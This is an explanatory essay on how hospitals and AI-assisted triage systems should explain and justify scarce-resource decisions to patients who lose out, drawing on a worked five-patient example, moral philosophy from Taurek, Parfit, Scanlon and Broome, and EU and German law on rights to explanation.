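# How AI should justify triage decisions to the people who lose out

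## What triage systems decide and who loses out

Triage means deciding who gets help first, or at all, when there is not enough for everyone who could benefit. The scarce resource may be intensive care beds, ventilators, donated organs, ambulances or people to search a collapsed building. Accounts of its history often begin with Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s. Armies then left their wounded where they fell until the fighting stopped, a wait that Larrey measured at 24 to 36 hours. His horse-drawn ambulances cut it to about an hour, as Basu (2026) recounts in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*. A surgeon who reaches the wounded that early finds more of them alive than one person can treat at once, and has to choose whom to treat first.

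Emergency departments do a milder version of this all day. Nurses rate each arrival from 1 to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index, which helps direct care to the patients in highest need (Berthold, 2024, *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*). On a normal day, the lowest-priority patients wait longer but still see a doctor. In a severe shortage, some patients get no critical care, even though they might benefit from it and would have received it in ordinary times. Pauls, Migneault and Bakewell (2020), who advised Canadian emergency physicians in the first weeks of COVID-19 in *Ethical considerations in the allocation of critical care resources*, thought this was the hardest feature of pandemic triage.

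A triage system has four parts: a shortage, an allocation rule, a score and a cut-off. The hospital should be able to prove the shortage, and Pauls and colleagues would require it to show that capacity is truly overwhelmed before it applies any criteria. The allocation rule is the stated principle for ranking people, such as greatest expected benefit, greatest urgency or a lottery. Unless the rule is a lottery, a score turns facts about each person into a place in the ranking. The cut-off is the point in the ranking where the supply runs out.

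The cut-off usually depends on supply and on who else is waiting, so the same patient with the same score may get a bed on Monday and none on Thursday. When a patient is refused, the true explanation is therefore often "the beds ran out before we reached you" rather than "you were too ill to treat".

### Five patients and three beds

In a hypothetical case, five patients need intensive care and the hospital has three beds. For each patient, doctors or a model have estimated the chance of survival with a bed and without one. The difference between the two is the estimated benefit of a bed for that patient.

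| Patient | Survival with a bed | Survival without a bed | Gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| B | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| C | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| D | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| E | 35% | 3% | 32 points |

The expected number of survivors under a rule is the sum of the "with" chances of the three patients who get beds and the "without" chances of the two who do not. If the hospital ranks by gain, the beds go to C, D and A, and the sum is 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.03, or 2.68.

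| Rule | Who gets a bed | Who does not | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest gain | C, D, A | B, E | 2.68 |
| Best survival with treatment | D, B, C | A, E | 2.63 |
| Greatest urgency (worst survival without a bed) | E, A, C | B, D | 2.60 |
| Lottery | any three, by chance | any two, by chance | 2.57 (average) |

The rules would save similar numbers of people. Across a hundred such nights, ranking by gain would save about eleven more people than a lottery and eight more than ranking by urgency. Those lives matter, but the choice of rule affects who survives far more than how many survive. Patient E, for example, ranks first by urgency, fourth by gain and last by survival with treatment, and would have a three-in-five chance of being chosen in a lottery.

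Suppose that the hospital ranks by gain. B and E both go without a bed, but B still has an even chance of living. E has a 3 per cent chance and would have had 35 per cent with a bed. E lost the last bed to A by three points, a gap that ordinary forecast error alone could produce. The hospital must therefore answer E. E lost because the bed would have added slightly less to E's chance of survival than to A's. The most obvious explanation, that E had a poor prognosis, would misstate the rule, because B also lost despite having an 80 per cent chance of surviving with a bed.

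### The scores and software in use

Real protocols seldom have two precise survival figures for each patient. The usual tool in intensive care is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4: brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. The total ranges from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse organ failure.

Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) note in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA was designed to describe organ failure, not to predict death, though later work tied it strongly to mortality. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues tested the 2025 update on 3.34 million intensive care stays in nine countries. The first-day score is useful, but its predictions for any one patient are far from certain. When one patient who died in intensive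 care and one who did not are chosen at random, the score picks out the one who died about 79% of the time, compared with 77% for the old version.

The patients behind those figures were all in intensive care already, so the score also tracks only how people fare with treatment, not how they would have fared without it. A hospital that gives beds to the patients with the fewest points is therefore applying something close to the "best survival with treatment" rule, whatever its policy says about benefit. In the invented case, that would put B ahead of A. The distinction matters in practice because the guidelines of 26 US states, including two unofficial guidelines, used SOFA-based scoring when Caraccio, White and Jotwani (2020) tabulated them during the pandemic in *No protocol and no liability*.

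A nurse can calculate a SOFA score on paper, but most American hospitals now also use machine-learning forecasts. *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (Healthcare Brew, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of hospitals surveyed in 2024 had predictive AI built into their patient records, up from 66 per cent a year before. The most common use was to predict inpatients' outcomes. These predictions don't ration care by themselves, but they are the kind of number that a rationing rule needs.

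Emergency departments have gone further towards using AI for triage proper. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The wider evidence is weaker. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies published up to the end of 2025, so their review does not cover the newest models. They found that the tools separated sicker from less sick adults well, but few studies had checked the forecasts at other hospitals or at the thresholds where staff would act on them. Using assumed thresholds, they estimated that AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits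 but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. In a crowded department, a false alarm makes somebody else wait longer.

The public has had the least warning about AI triage in ambulance dispatch. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, and that staff mostly wanted it for routine work such as transcription and translation. Seattle's Fire Department uses it for weightier decisions. Beekman (2026) reported in the city's main newspaper that software from the Danish company Corti listens to medical calls and prompts dispatchers to route some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The live prompts began in December 2023, according to GeekWire. More than two and a half years later, the title of the department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) still included the word "pilot".

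Systems for mass-casualty rescue are at the trial stage. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a University of Maryland team sent drones and three robot dogs into a simulated tornado strike on an open-air market with 54 victims, some trapped in cellars and collapsed buildings. The team won $1.5 million, as Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. A language-model prototype in INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) is aimed instead at patients who look well but are not, such as a man walking about with a small head wound who takes blood thinners. On 100 textbook cases it matched the correct Emergency Severity Index level 56 times, about the human rate, and rated only two patients as less urgent than they were. It ran on a small open model, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest systems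 of late 2026 could do.

In nearly all these settings the software advises and a person decides. Organ allocation comes closest to letting the software decide, since in the UK a computed score sets the order in which patients are offered many donated livers. Elsewhere a nurse, doctor or dispatcher makes the final decision, and *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* (2025), a review of 27 papers, found wide agreement that this should continue. The review lists automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's output, among the known risks. It found no prospective clinical study of AI triage as of July 2025, so there was little evidence on how often staff overrule the advice. Even when the software only advises, it can be the reason someone loses out. If a caller waits because a dispatcher followed a prompt, an explanation that leaves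 out the prompt is incomplete.

### Four ways to lose

E's case is a refusal, in which a patient asks for something that would help and the hospital gives it to others. Three other kinds of loss need different answers.

Some people lose treatment that they already have. Pauls and colleagues want triage teams to keep reassessing patients in intensive care to check that they still benefit. If patient A fails to improve and a new patient arrives with more to gain, such a protocol can give A's bed to the new patient. If only expected benefit counts, this is no different from refusing to admit A in the first place. Many people feel that it is different, and the law may also treat it differently. Caraccio and colleagues note that even writers who favoured legal immunity for doctors in emergencies would have withheld it from a doctor who takes one patient off a ventilator to benefit another.

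Others only drop down a list. They wait minutes longer in a waiting room or months longer on a transplant register, and often they never learn that anyone ranked them. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study at UT Southwestern Medical Center that used real emergency records. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, although only one later got worse, and had AI models choose whom to see first. Then they changed one detail in the record. Across 221,556 tests, a single stigmatising label moved some of the high-risk patients down the order. Patients moved down for this reason have a strong complaint but no way to find out about it.

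The last kind of loser belongs to a group that the rule disfavours. Sometimes the rule names the group, as when Louisiana's guidelines, in the table by Caraccio and colleagues, listed severe dementia as an exclusion. More often the effect comes through the score. African American patients are three times as likely as white patients to have kidney failure, and SOFA adds points for failing kidneys, so a rule that never mentions race can still lower Black patients' priority. The 2025 update of SOFA comes with instructions for telling long-standing organ damage from sudden deterioration, which may reduce the effect where staff follow them. Rechecking one patient's numbers doesn't resolve this complaint, because the objection is to the rule and the numbers may be correct. Anyone in the group can raise it, including people who got a bed.

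### Notice, explanation, justification and appeal

Whatever the loss, a hospital can do four separate things for the person who bears it, and official language tends to run them together.

Notice means telling E that a decision took place: there were too few beds, the hospital ranked patients by a score, and E did not get a bed. It is the least demanding of the four, and Seattle did not provide it. The Fire Department confirmed to Beekman that callers had not been told about the software and that there had been no public review. Callers who do not know about the software cannot ask what it did. In The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026), the privacy lawyer Jevan Hutson said that "the governance is not matching the stakes," though he did not object to AI on emergency calls as such.

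An explanation is an account of how the system reached its output. E's explanation would be that the estimates were 35 per cent with a bed and 3 per cent without, a gain of 32 points, and that the last bed went to someone with a gain of 35 points. All of that can be accurate without helping E's family understand why anyone should rank people by gain.

A justification addresses that question by explaining why the decision is right, in reasons that the person affected can understand and assess. Here the hospital would have to defend the gain rule itself to someone whom the urgency rule would have put first. Pauls and colleagues recommend telling families that the pandemic is the reason for withholding resources, that the decision follows objective and broadly accepted guidelines, and that all other useful care will continue. This is humane and probably good practice, but most of it is notice.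 Telling E that the guidelines are broadly accepted doesn't give E any of the reasons other people have for accepting them.

An appeal is a request that someone with the power to change the decision review it. Pauls and colleagues found arguments for and against a formal appeals process and did not take a side, though they reminded physicians that families can always complain to the hospital or the regulator, or sue. An appeal needs more than a sympathetic listener, because a small change in one patient's estimate can take a bed from another. If a review puts E's chance with a bed at 39 per cent instead of 35, E's gain rises to 36 points, E takes the third bed, and the hospital owes A the explanation instead.

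## What is owed to the person who is refused

Suppose the review does not change E's estimate. E's daughter now knows how the hospital reached its decision, and she asks why it ranks people by gain at all. A doctor tells her, truthfully, that the rule saves more lives than drawing lots would. That is a very strong reason for a hospital board to adopt the rule. It is less clear that it gives E a reason to accept the result, since the extra survivors are other people.

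### Whether a total is a reason for E

Utilitarians judge acts and rules by the total well-being they produce, and they think that total is all the reason anyone needs. On their view, E got the same consideration as everybody else, since E's 32 points counted on the same terms as A's 35. The total was simply higher with A in the bed. Scanlon argues against utilitarianism in *Contractualism and utilitarianism* (1982) but grants its appeal. Facts about how well people's lives go plainly matter, and many people cannot see what else could matter fundamentally. If nothing else does, and nobody's life counts for more than another's, maximising the total seems to follow.

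*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) is the classic attack on adding up different people's losses. Taurek imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people think that whoever holds the drug should save the five, but Taurek argued that nobody is obliged to. He first supposed that the drug belongs to David, and thought that David could keep it without wronging anyone. Someone trying to talk him out of it would have to argue that five deaths are worse than one, and David could reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and theirs are worse for them. Taurek could find no reason to give David for preferring that the five live. He then argued that a bystander with no special duties may do for David whatever David may do for himself.

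Taurek argues that different people's losses don't add up to a greater loss for any one of them. If fifty people each have a mild headache, nobody has a migraine, and if five people die instead of David, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as his would have been. Taurek would therefore toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

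Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own, and that this permission does not extend to a bystander who would lose nothing either way. Otherwise a bystander would be permitted to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepted that conclusion, but very few others will. Parfit also thought that pain can be added up. Fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one headache, and "more suffering" means the same thing when the headaches belong to fifty people. Equal concern therefore requires saving the larger number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Cohen (2014), in *Don’t Count on Taurek*, adds that someone who ignores the numbers will end up making inconsistent choices.

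Parfit's case that five deaths are a worse outcome than one is stronger than the case against it. But this gives David no reason to welcome his own death, and Parfit's argument doesn't require it to. He allowed that a person can prefer the worse of two outcomes without any moral failing if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them. Likewise, the total can justify the hospital's choice even though E has no reason to be glad of it, and a doctor shouldn't expect the total to console E's daughter.

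Taurek also made an exception that matters more for hospitals than his coin flip does. In his example, a volcano is erupting on an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south, and a coast guard captain must choose which group to rescue with his one ship. The captain does not own the ship, and everyone on the island has an equal claim to its use, so he cannot choose as he pleases and owes a justification to the people he leaves behind. Taurek thought the captain could justify saving the larger group because everyone could have agreed to a policy of saving the most people before they knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. That policy would have given each of them the best chance of rescue, so nobody has to concede that his own death matters less.

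The argument depends on people not knowing in advance that they will lose. If most islanders live in the north and a few have always lived in the south, the southerners do know. An equal share in the ship is worth less to them than to the northerners, and Taurek thought it would be pointless to tell them that morality requires them to accept the policy anyway.

### The rule that nobody could reasonably reject

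E's claim competes only with A's, because each bed holds one patient, whereas David's competes with the claims of five people. The hospital can therefore defend its choice to E without adding different people's losses together. Scanlon's contractualism is the moral theory best suited to that kind of defence.

On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". The people in this imagined agreement all want rules that the others can live with too. It would be unreasonable for one of them to reject a rule because it burdens him if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject rather than accept because some people are self-sacrificing. An unusually generous patient might reasonably agree to give up a bed, but that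 would not show that a rule may demand the same of everyone. The test also covers patients who are unconscious or confused, as many in intensive care are, because a trustee can ask what it would be reasonable to reject on their behalf.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that individuals may object only for themselves, so complaints are compared one person at a time, and many small ones cannot be combined to outweigh one large one. If A gets the last bed, E loses 32 percentage points of survival chance, and if E gets it, A loses 35. A's complaint is therefore larger, and the hospital can tell E that another person stood to lose slightly more. This reason is addressed to E in a way that the total is not, because it would have counted in E's favour if the two figures had been reversed.

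But this is a weak reason. Scanlon also gives weight to how badly off a person would be in absolute terms, and without the bed E has a 3 per cent chance while A has 20 per cent. Someone who takes that seriously could easily think E's worse position outweighs a three-point difference in gain.

The result changes again when E objects to the whole rule and proposes a lottery for all three beds, which would give each patient a three-in-five chance of a bed.

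| Patient | Survival under a lottery | Survival under the gain rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.0% | 55.0% | +14.0 points |
| B | 68.0% | 50.0% | −18.0 points |
| C | 52.0% | 70.0% | +18.0 points |
| D | 74.0% | 90.0% | +16.0 points |
| E | 22.2% | 3.0% | −19.2 points |
| Average | 51.4% | 53.6% | +2.2 points |

E loses 19.2 points if the hospital moves from the lottery to the gain rule. The largest loss from moving the other way is C's, at 18 points. E therefore has the largest individual complaint, and is also the worst off. If only individual complaints count, the hospital should use the lottery and accept about eleven more deaths in every hundred such nights.

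Many people will take that as an objection to the theory. Parfit (2003) argued in *Justifiability to each person* that if Scanlon's test considers only the reasons of single individuals, it could force rescuers to give everyone an equal chance and so save fewer lives. Scanlon's 1982 essay left open how numbers might count. His later book, *What We Owe to Each Other*, lets them break a tie. When one person's claim on each side balances the other, an additional person must make some difference, or that person's presence would count for nothing. This helps against Taurek, but it helps less with E, whose complaint is not quite tied with anybody's.

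Some complaints have nothing to do with survival chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two rules impose the same burdens on the same number of people, one by race and the other at random, a person can reject the racial rule for what it implies about his standing. A patient whom Louisiana's guidelines excluded for severe dementia had this kind of objection. The objection would hold even if the patient would have come last under every other rule, because the guidelines excluded the patient before comparing patients at all.

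### Before and after E's condition is known

Contractualists disagree about whether to measure a person's complaint against a rule by the chances the rule gave them beforehand (ex ante) or by how they actually fare (ex post).

Suppose someone does not yet know which of the five patients he will be and thinks each equally likely. His chance of survival is the average of theirs, which is 53.6 per cent under the gain rule and 51.4 per cent under a lottery. If he cares only about surviving, he should choose the gain rule. Being cautious makes no difference, because he will either live or die, and the 53.6 per cent already includes the one-in-five risk of being E. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar argument to defend whatever policy gives the highest average well-being.

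Scanlon thought that imagining oneself in ignorance answered the wrong question. It is a useful check on bias, but what a self-interested gambler would pick is different from what everyone could reasonably be asked to live with. A policy can produce the highest average by helping many people a little while leaving a few in a terrible position, and those few can still object to it. In the hospital's case, the average rises by about two points while E loses 19 and B loses 18.

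Judging everything ex post also has an awkward result. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another kills one child in every thousand at random and leaves the rest healthy. A dead child has a stronger complaint than any single child with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours the first vaccine. Many parents would prefer the one-in-a-thousand risk, and the ex ante view supports that choice. But most people would refuse to use the second vaccine if the doctors had a list of the thousand children it would kill, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

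On the night, the hospital has E's name and the estimates, so it knows whom the gain rule will leave out. Anyone who defends the rule ex ante must therefore explain why the hospital should reason as though it lacked this information. A decent answer is that the hospital must choose a rule before the patients arrive and then keep to it. But this only supports being consistent, and a lottery announced in advance would be just as consistent.

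In a harder version of the vaccine case, the thousand children are doomed by their genes and nobody has time to find out who they are. As far as each parent knows, the risk is one in a thousand, but for those children the harm was always certain. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that contractualists should discount complaints by the objective risk a person ran, not by the epistemic risk, which reflects only what people knew. A draw held tonight would give E an objective three-in-five chance of a bed. Whether E ever had an objective chance of being C depends on how E fell ill.

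If E was healthy a month ago and then caught a virus, E could easily have arrived in C's condition, so the 53.6 per cent describes a bargain from which E stood to benefit. If E has had failing kidneys for twenty years, E was probably always going to arrive with a poor estimate. In that case, the rule reduced E's chance from 22.2 per cent to close to 3 per cent from the day the hospital adopted it. Patients like this are in the position of Taurek's southerners. They are also unevenly distributed across the population, as the effect of SOFA's kidney points on Black patients shows. Before a hospital defends its rule as a good bet for everyone, it should check which patients could expect to do worse under it.

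### What a lottery would give E

The philosopher John Broome offers a different account of what E has lost. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that a utilitarian approach cannot properly explain why it sometimes seems fair to choose people by chance. On his view, some reasons for giving a person a good are claims that the person holds, and fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something indivisible, giving each of them an equal chance of getting it partly satisfies each claim. The losers still go without the good, but their claims had some effect on the outcome, whereas E's claim had no effect under the gain rule.

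This can work even when claims are unequal. Suppose each patient's claim is as strong as their gain from a bed, and the hospital runs a weighted lottery that gives stronger claims better chances. C would get a bed about 74 per cent of the time, E 53 per cent and B, the weakest claimant, 49 per cent. The expected number of survivors would be 2.60, against 2.68 under the gain rule and 2.57 under the plain lottery. Under the gain rule, a three-point gap between A and E decides which of them gets a bed, while under the weighted lottery it makes a difference of about five points in their chances of getting one.

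*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as holding that fairness is perfectly achieved when all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. By that standard the hospital could be perfectly fair by leaving all three beds empty, and 1.48 of the five patients would be expected to survive. Fairness in this sense therefore can't be all that matters, and Broome did not think it was. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he concluded that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that a rescuer should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness.

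That conclusion is stark for one life against five, but between A and E the greater good amounts to three percentage points. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* rejects Taurek's view that numbers never count, but suggests that tossing a coin may still be right when two groups are nearly the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because the value of giving everyone a chance may then exceed the value of one more life. If the hospital gave C and D their beds and tossed a coin between A and E for the third, E's chance of survival would rise from 3 per cent to 19. On average, the hospital would lose one and a half more lives in every hundred such nights, if the estimates are accurate enough for a three-point gap to be real.

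The case for that coin toss is good, though B would object to it. B's gain is 30 points, only two behind E's, and if a three-point gap is too small to decide between A and E, a two-point gap is hardly enough to exclude B. Adding B to the draw raises the loss to 2.7 lives per hundred nights. The hospital has to set a cutoff somewhere, and whoever falls just outside it will have the same complaint E has now. But if the hospital based the cutoff on the known error of the estimates, it could at least show that person the basis for it.

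### A justification that E may still refuse

Every available rule leaves someone with a serious complaint. E is 19 points worse off under the gain rule than under a lottery, while C is 18 points worse off under the lottery. Ranking by urgency would give a bed to E instead of D, cutting D's chance of survival from 90 per cent to 50. Philosophers still disagree after decades of work about which of these complaints should prevail, so a hospital cannot treat E's objection as a failure to understand. It has to offer a justification that holds even if E rejects it.

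Such a justification should begin by admitting the loss. Parfit, who would have saved the five, added in a footnote that David's death is undeserved and that it is "in a way" unfair that his claim is outweighed. He thought a coin toss would only transfer this unfairness to someone else. E's claim to a bed was also a good one that lost to another, and this affects what the hospital still owes E. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims of a justified risk should still receive compensation. If a fair bet beforehand cancelled every complaint, the hospital would owe E nothing more once the bet was lost, and few people believe that. Money would be little use to E, but the hospital can keep giving all other care and put E back into the ranking as soon as a bed comes free.

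The reason given for refusing E should be the comparison with A, including how close it was. The justification should also include the hospital's reason for having the rule, which is that it saves more lives. If that is the only reason given, E's daughter has to work out for herself that her parent lost out in the calculation.

The hospital should also avoid claiming that E agreed. Scanlon held that a justification can be adequate even if the other person rejects it, and that a bad one does not become good because they accept it. So the hospital does not need E's consent, and it gains nothing by inventing it. Even Taurek, describing the islanders who had supposedly agreed to the captain's policy, added the words "theoretically, anyway". An argument about what people would have chosen in ignorance can show that a rule was a good bet for them, but not that they agreed to it.

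The hospital might tell E something like this: "Five people needed intensive care and we had three beds. We gave the last one to someone it was slightly more likely to save than you, though our estimates may be wrong. You have lost a real chance of surviving, through no fault of your own. We use this rule because it saves more people than the others we considered, and because it gives better odds to anyone who can't know in advance how they will fall ill. Nobody asked you to agree to it, and you may think we should have drawn lots." If E has had kidney disease for twenty years, the hospital should leave out the part about better odds, because E did know in advance.

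## What the law entitles them to be told

E's daughter has some legal rights to information, but they depend on the country and on how the hospital reached its decision. In Europe, rights to an explanation mostly belong to people assessed by an automated system. German constitutional law and American disability law deal more with which reasons a hospital may act on than with what it must tell anyone. The table applies each law to E's case, assuming that a model produced the survival estimates and a doctor approved the ranking.

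| Law | Does it apply if a doctor signs off? | How soon must the answer come? | What must the hospital provide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law: automated decisions | Only if the sign-off is close to a formality | One month, or up to three for complex requests | The procedure and principles actually applied to E's data |
| EU privacy law: access to data | Yes | The same | A copy of E's data, including the estimates |
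| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the system qualifies, and arguably not before December 2027 | No fixed deadline | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| German constitution | Yes | No deadline | No explanation, but the state must protect disabled patients |
| US disability rule | Yes | No deadline | No explanation, but some reasons are unlawful |
| UK data protection law | Only if the doctor's involvement is not meaningful | Usually one month on request | Information about the decision and a way to contest it |

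### The GDPR and the doctor's signature

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

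The case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain it. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

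If this ruling covered E, the hospital would have to say which of E's data the model used and how they led to a gain of 32 points. It could add that E needed more than 35 points to get the last bed, but that figure comes from A's medical data. When an explanation would reveal another person's data or a trade secret, the Court requires the organisation to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person asking may see. A hospital can often avoid this by giving the cut-off and nothing else about A, though on a small ward E's family may still guess who A was.

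But the ruling may not cover E. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that a clinician usually remains the formal decision-maker, so the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. The Court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling, from 2023, makes it harder for hospitals to use that oversight to avoid explaining. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A doctor who approves every ranking within seconds is drawing strongly on the score, but one who examines E, questions the estimates and sometimes changes the order probably isn't. *SCHUFA* concerned contracts, though, so a hospital could argue that it does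 not extend to intensive care.

If a hospital lost this argument, letting the model decide could itself have been unlawful, even if the hospital explained the decision. Article 22(4) forbids fully automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest.

E also has a simpler option, which is available even if a doctor made the final decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and the Court of Justice treated the credit profile Dun & Bradstreet generated as something CK could obtain in this way. E can therefore ask for the 35 and 3 per cent estimates, which would at least let E's daughter check whether the hospital had the facts right.

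The GDPR gives an organisation one month to answer a request, and two more if the request is complex. These deadlines suit credit applicants better than intensive care patients. While E is alive, E's daughter needs authority to make the request on E's behalf. E could easily die before the answer is due, and because the GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, the daughter would then have to rely on national law.

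### The AI Act's broader right

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* (European Union, 2024) applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so a doctor's signature does not remove this right. A hospital could still argue that the model's estimate was only one consideration among several, because the recital explaining the article refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output.

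Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems and systems that classify emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give as an example a system that sets the order of patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. The guidelines also include software that analyses emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition and assists the call-taker, similar to the software Seattle's dispatchers use. Software that only transcribes calls is not included.

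None of the draft's triage examples concerns intensive care beds. The draft excludes software that estimates healing times for bed management. A hospital might try to describe its model that way, but the description poorly fits a system that ranks patients by their chance of survival. E could also rely on another entry in Annex III, for systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Under that entry, the Commission counts a system that ranks people for a limited number of home-care hours as high-risk. Ranking patients for a limited number of beds looks very similar, as long as the hospital counts as a public authority or acts for one.

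A bigger difficulty is that software that predicts a patient's survival is probably a medical device. Devices can be high-risk under a separate part of the Act, Annex I, which covers regulated products. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes a lawyer who puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa, the level at which an independent body must approve the device. The Commission's draft classifies a triage system under Annex I if it meets the conditions for high-risk devices, and under Annex III if it is not a device. But Article 86 mentions only Annex III. On a strict reading, a patient could demand an explanation of a simple queueing tool but not of a model that estimated their chance of survival. E's lawyer would answer that Annex III lists emergency triage systems without excepting devices. That seems the better reading,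 since it would be odd for patients to lose the right as the software became more clinical, but the draft does not settle the question.

The Act's dates also leave it unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the postponement also covers the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A hospital asked for an explanation today can therefore argue that it has no "high-risk" system yet, while E's daughter can argue that Parliament could have delayed Article 86 and chose not to. The hospital's position is somewhat stronger, though outside court it would be hard to defend refusing to explain a life-or-death decision on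 this ground.

Many patients may have to wait beyond December 2027, because the European Union exempted high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them has also been postponed. For now, patients may have a right to ask about a system but no right under the Act to be told that it exists.

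### What counts as meaningful

Ankolekar argues that EU law gives patients grounds to seek an explanation but does not specify what counts as a meaningful one in medicine. In one example, an AI system rates a lung nodule as 87 per cent likely to be malignant. The patient asks why, and the radiologist can offer only a confidence score and a map of the areas the system weighted most heavily.

This is a fair criticism of the AI Act, which leaves "clear and meaningful" undefined. It is a little too strong for the GDPR, because *Dun & Bradstreet* rules out some inadequate answers and requires an account of what actually happened. That account would explain the result, but E's daughter wants a justification of the gain rule. Article 86 may help her slightly more, since the allocation rule is surely one of the "main elements of the decision", but neither law clearly requires the hospital to defend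 that rule.

Ankolekar proposes that patients should learn what the system recommends, how confident it is in practical terms, where it is known to perform poorly and what alternatives they have. Hospitals would then check whether patients could answer questions about these points after the conversation. That is a good standard for someone deciding whether to have a biopsy, but E is not choosing between treatments, so E also needs to know how many beds there were, what rule the hospital followed and how close the decision was.

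### Germany's limits on the reasons

In Germany, the most important rulings concern what doctors may count against a patient. In *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a complaint by people with disabilities who feared that doctors would pass them over if COVID-19 filled the intensive care wards. The court found that the legislature had breached the constitution by doing nothing to protect them.

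Germany's intensive care association had already published guidelines that forbade ranking patients by disability. But the guidelines were not binding, and they treated other serious illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor prognosis. The court thought doctors might confuse disability with those conditions or assume that disabled patients had worse chances. It held that the law must make doctors consider only a patient's short-term likelihood of surviving the acute illness. Lawmakers could choose how to achieve this, for example by requiring proper records or the involvement of several people in each decision.

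The legislature responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) describes. Doctors could rank patients only by their current, short-term probability of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against them. Two doctors, each with at least two years' intensive care experience, had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision, which the hospital had to document. The section also prohibited taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another, so A could have kept the bed even if someone with more to gain had arrived the next day.

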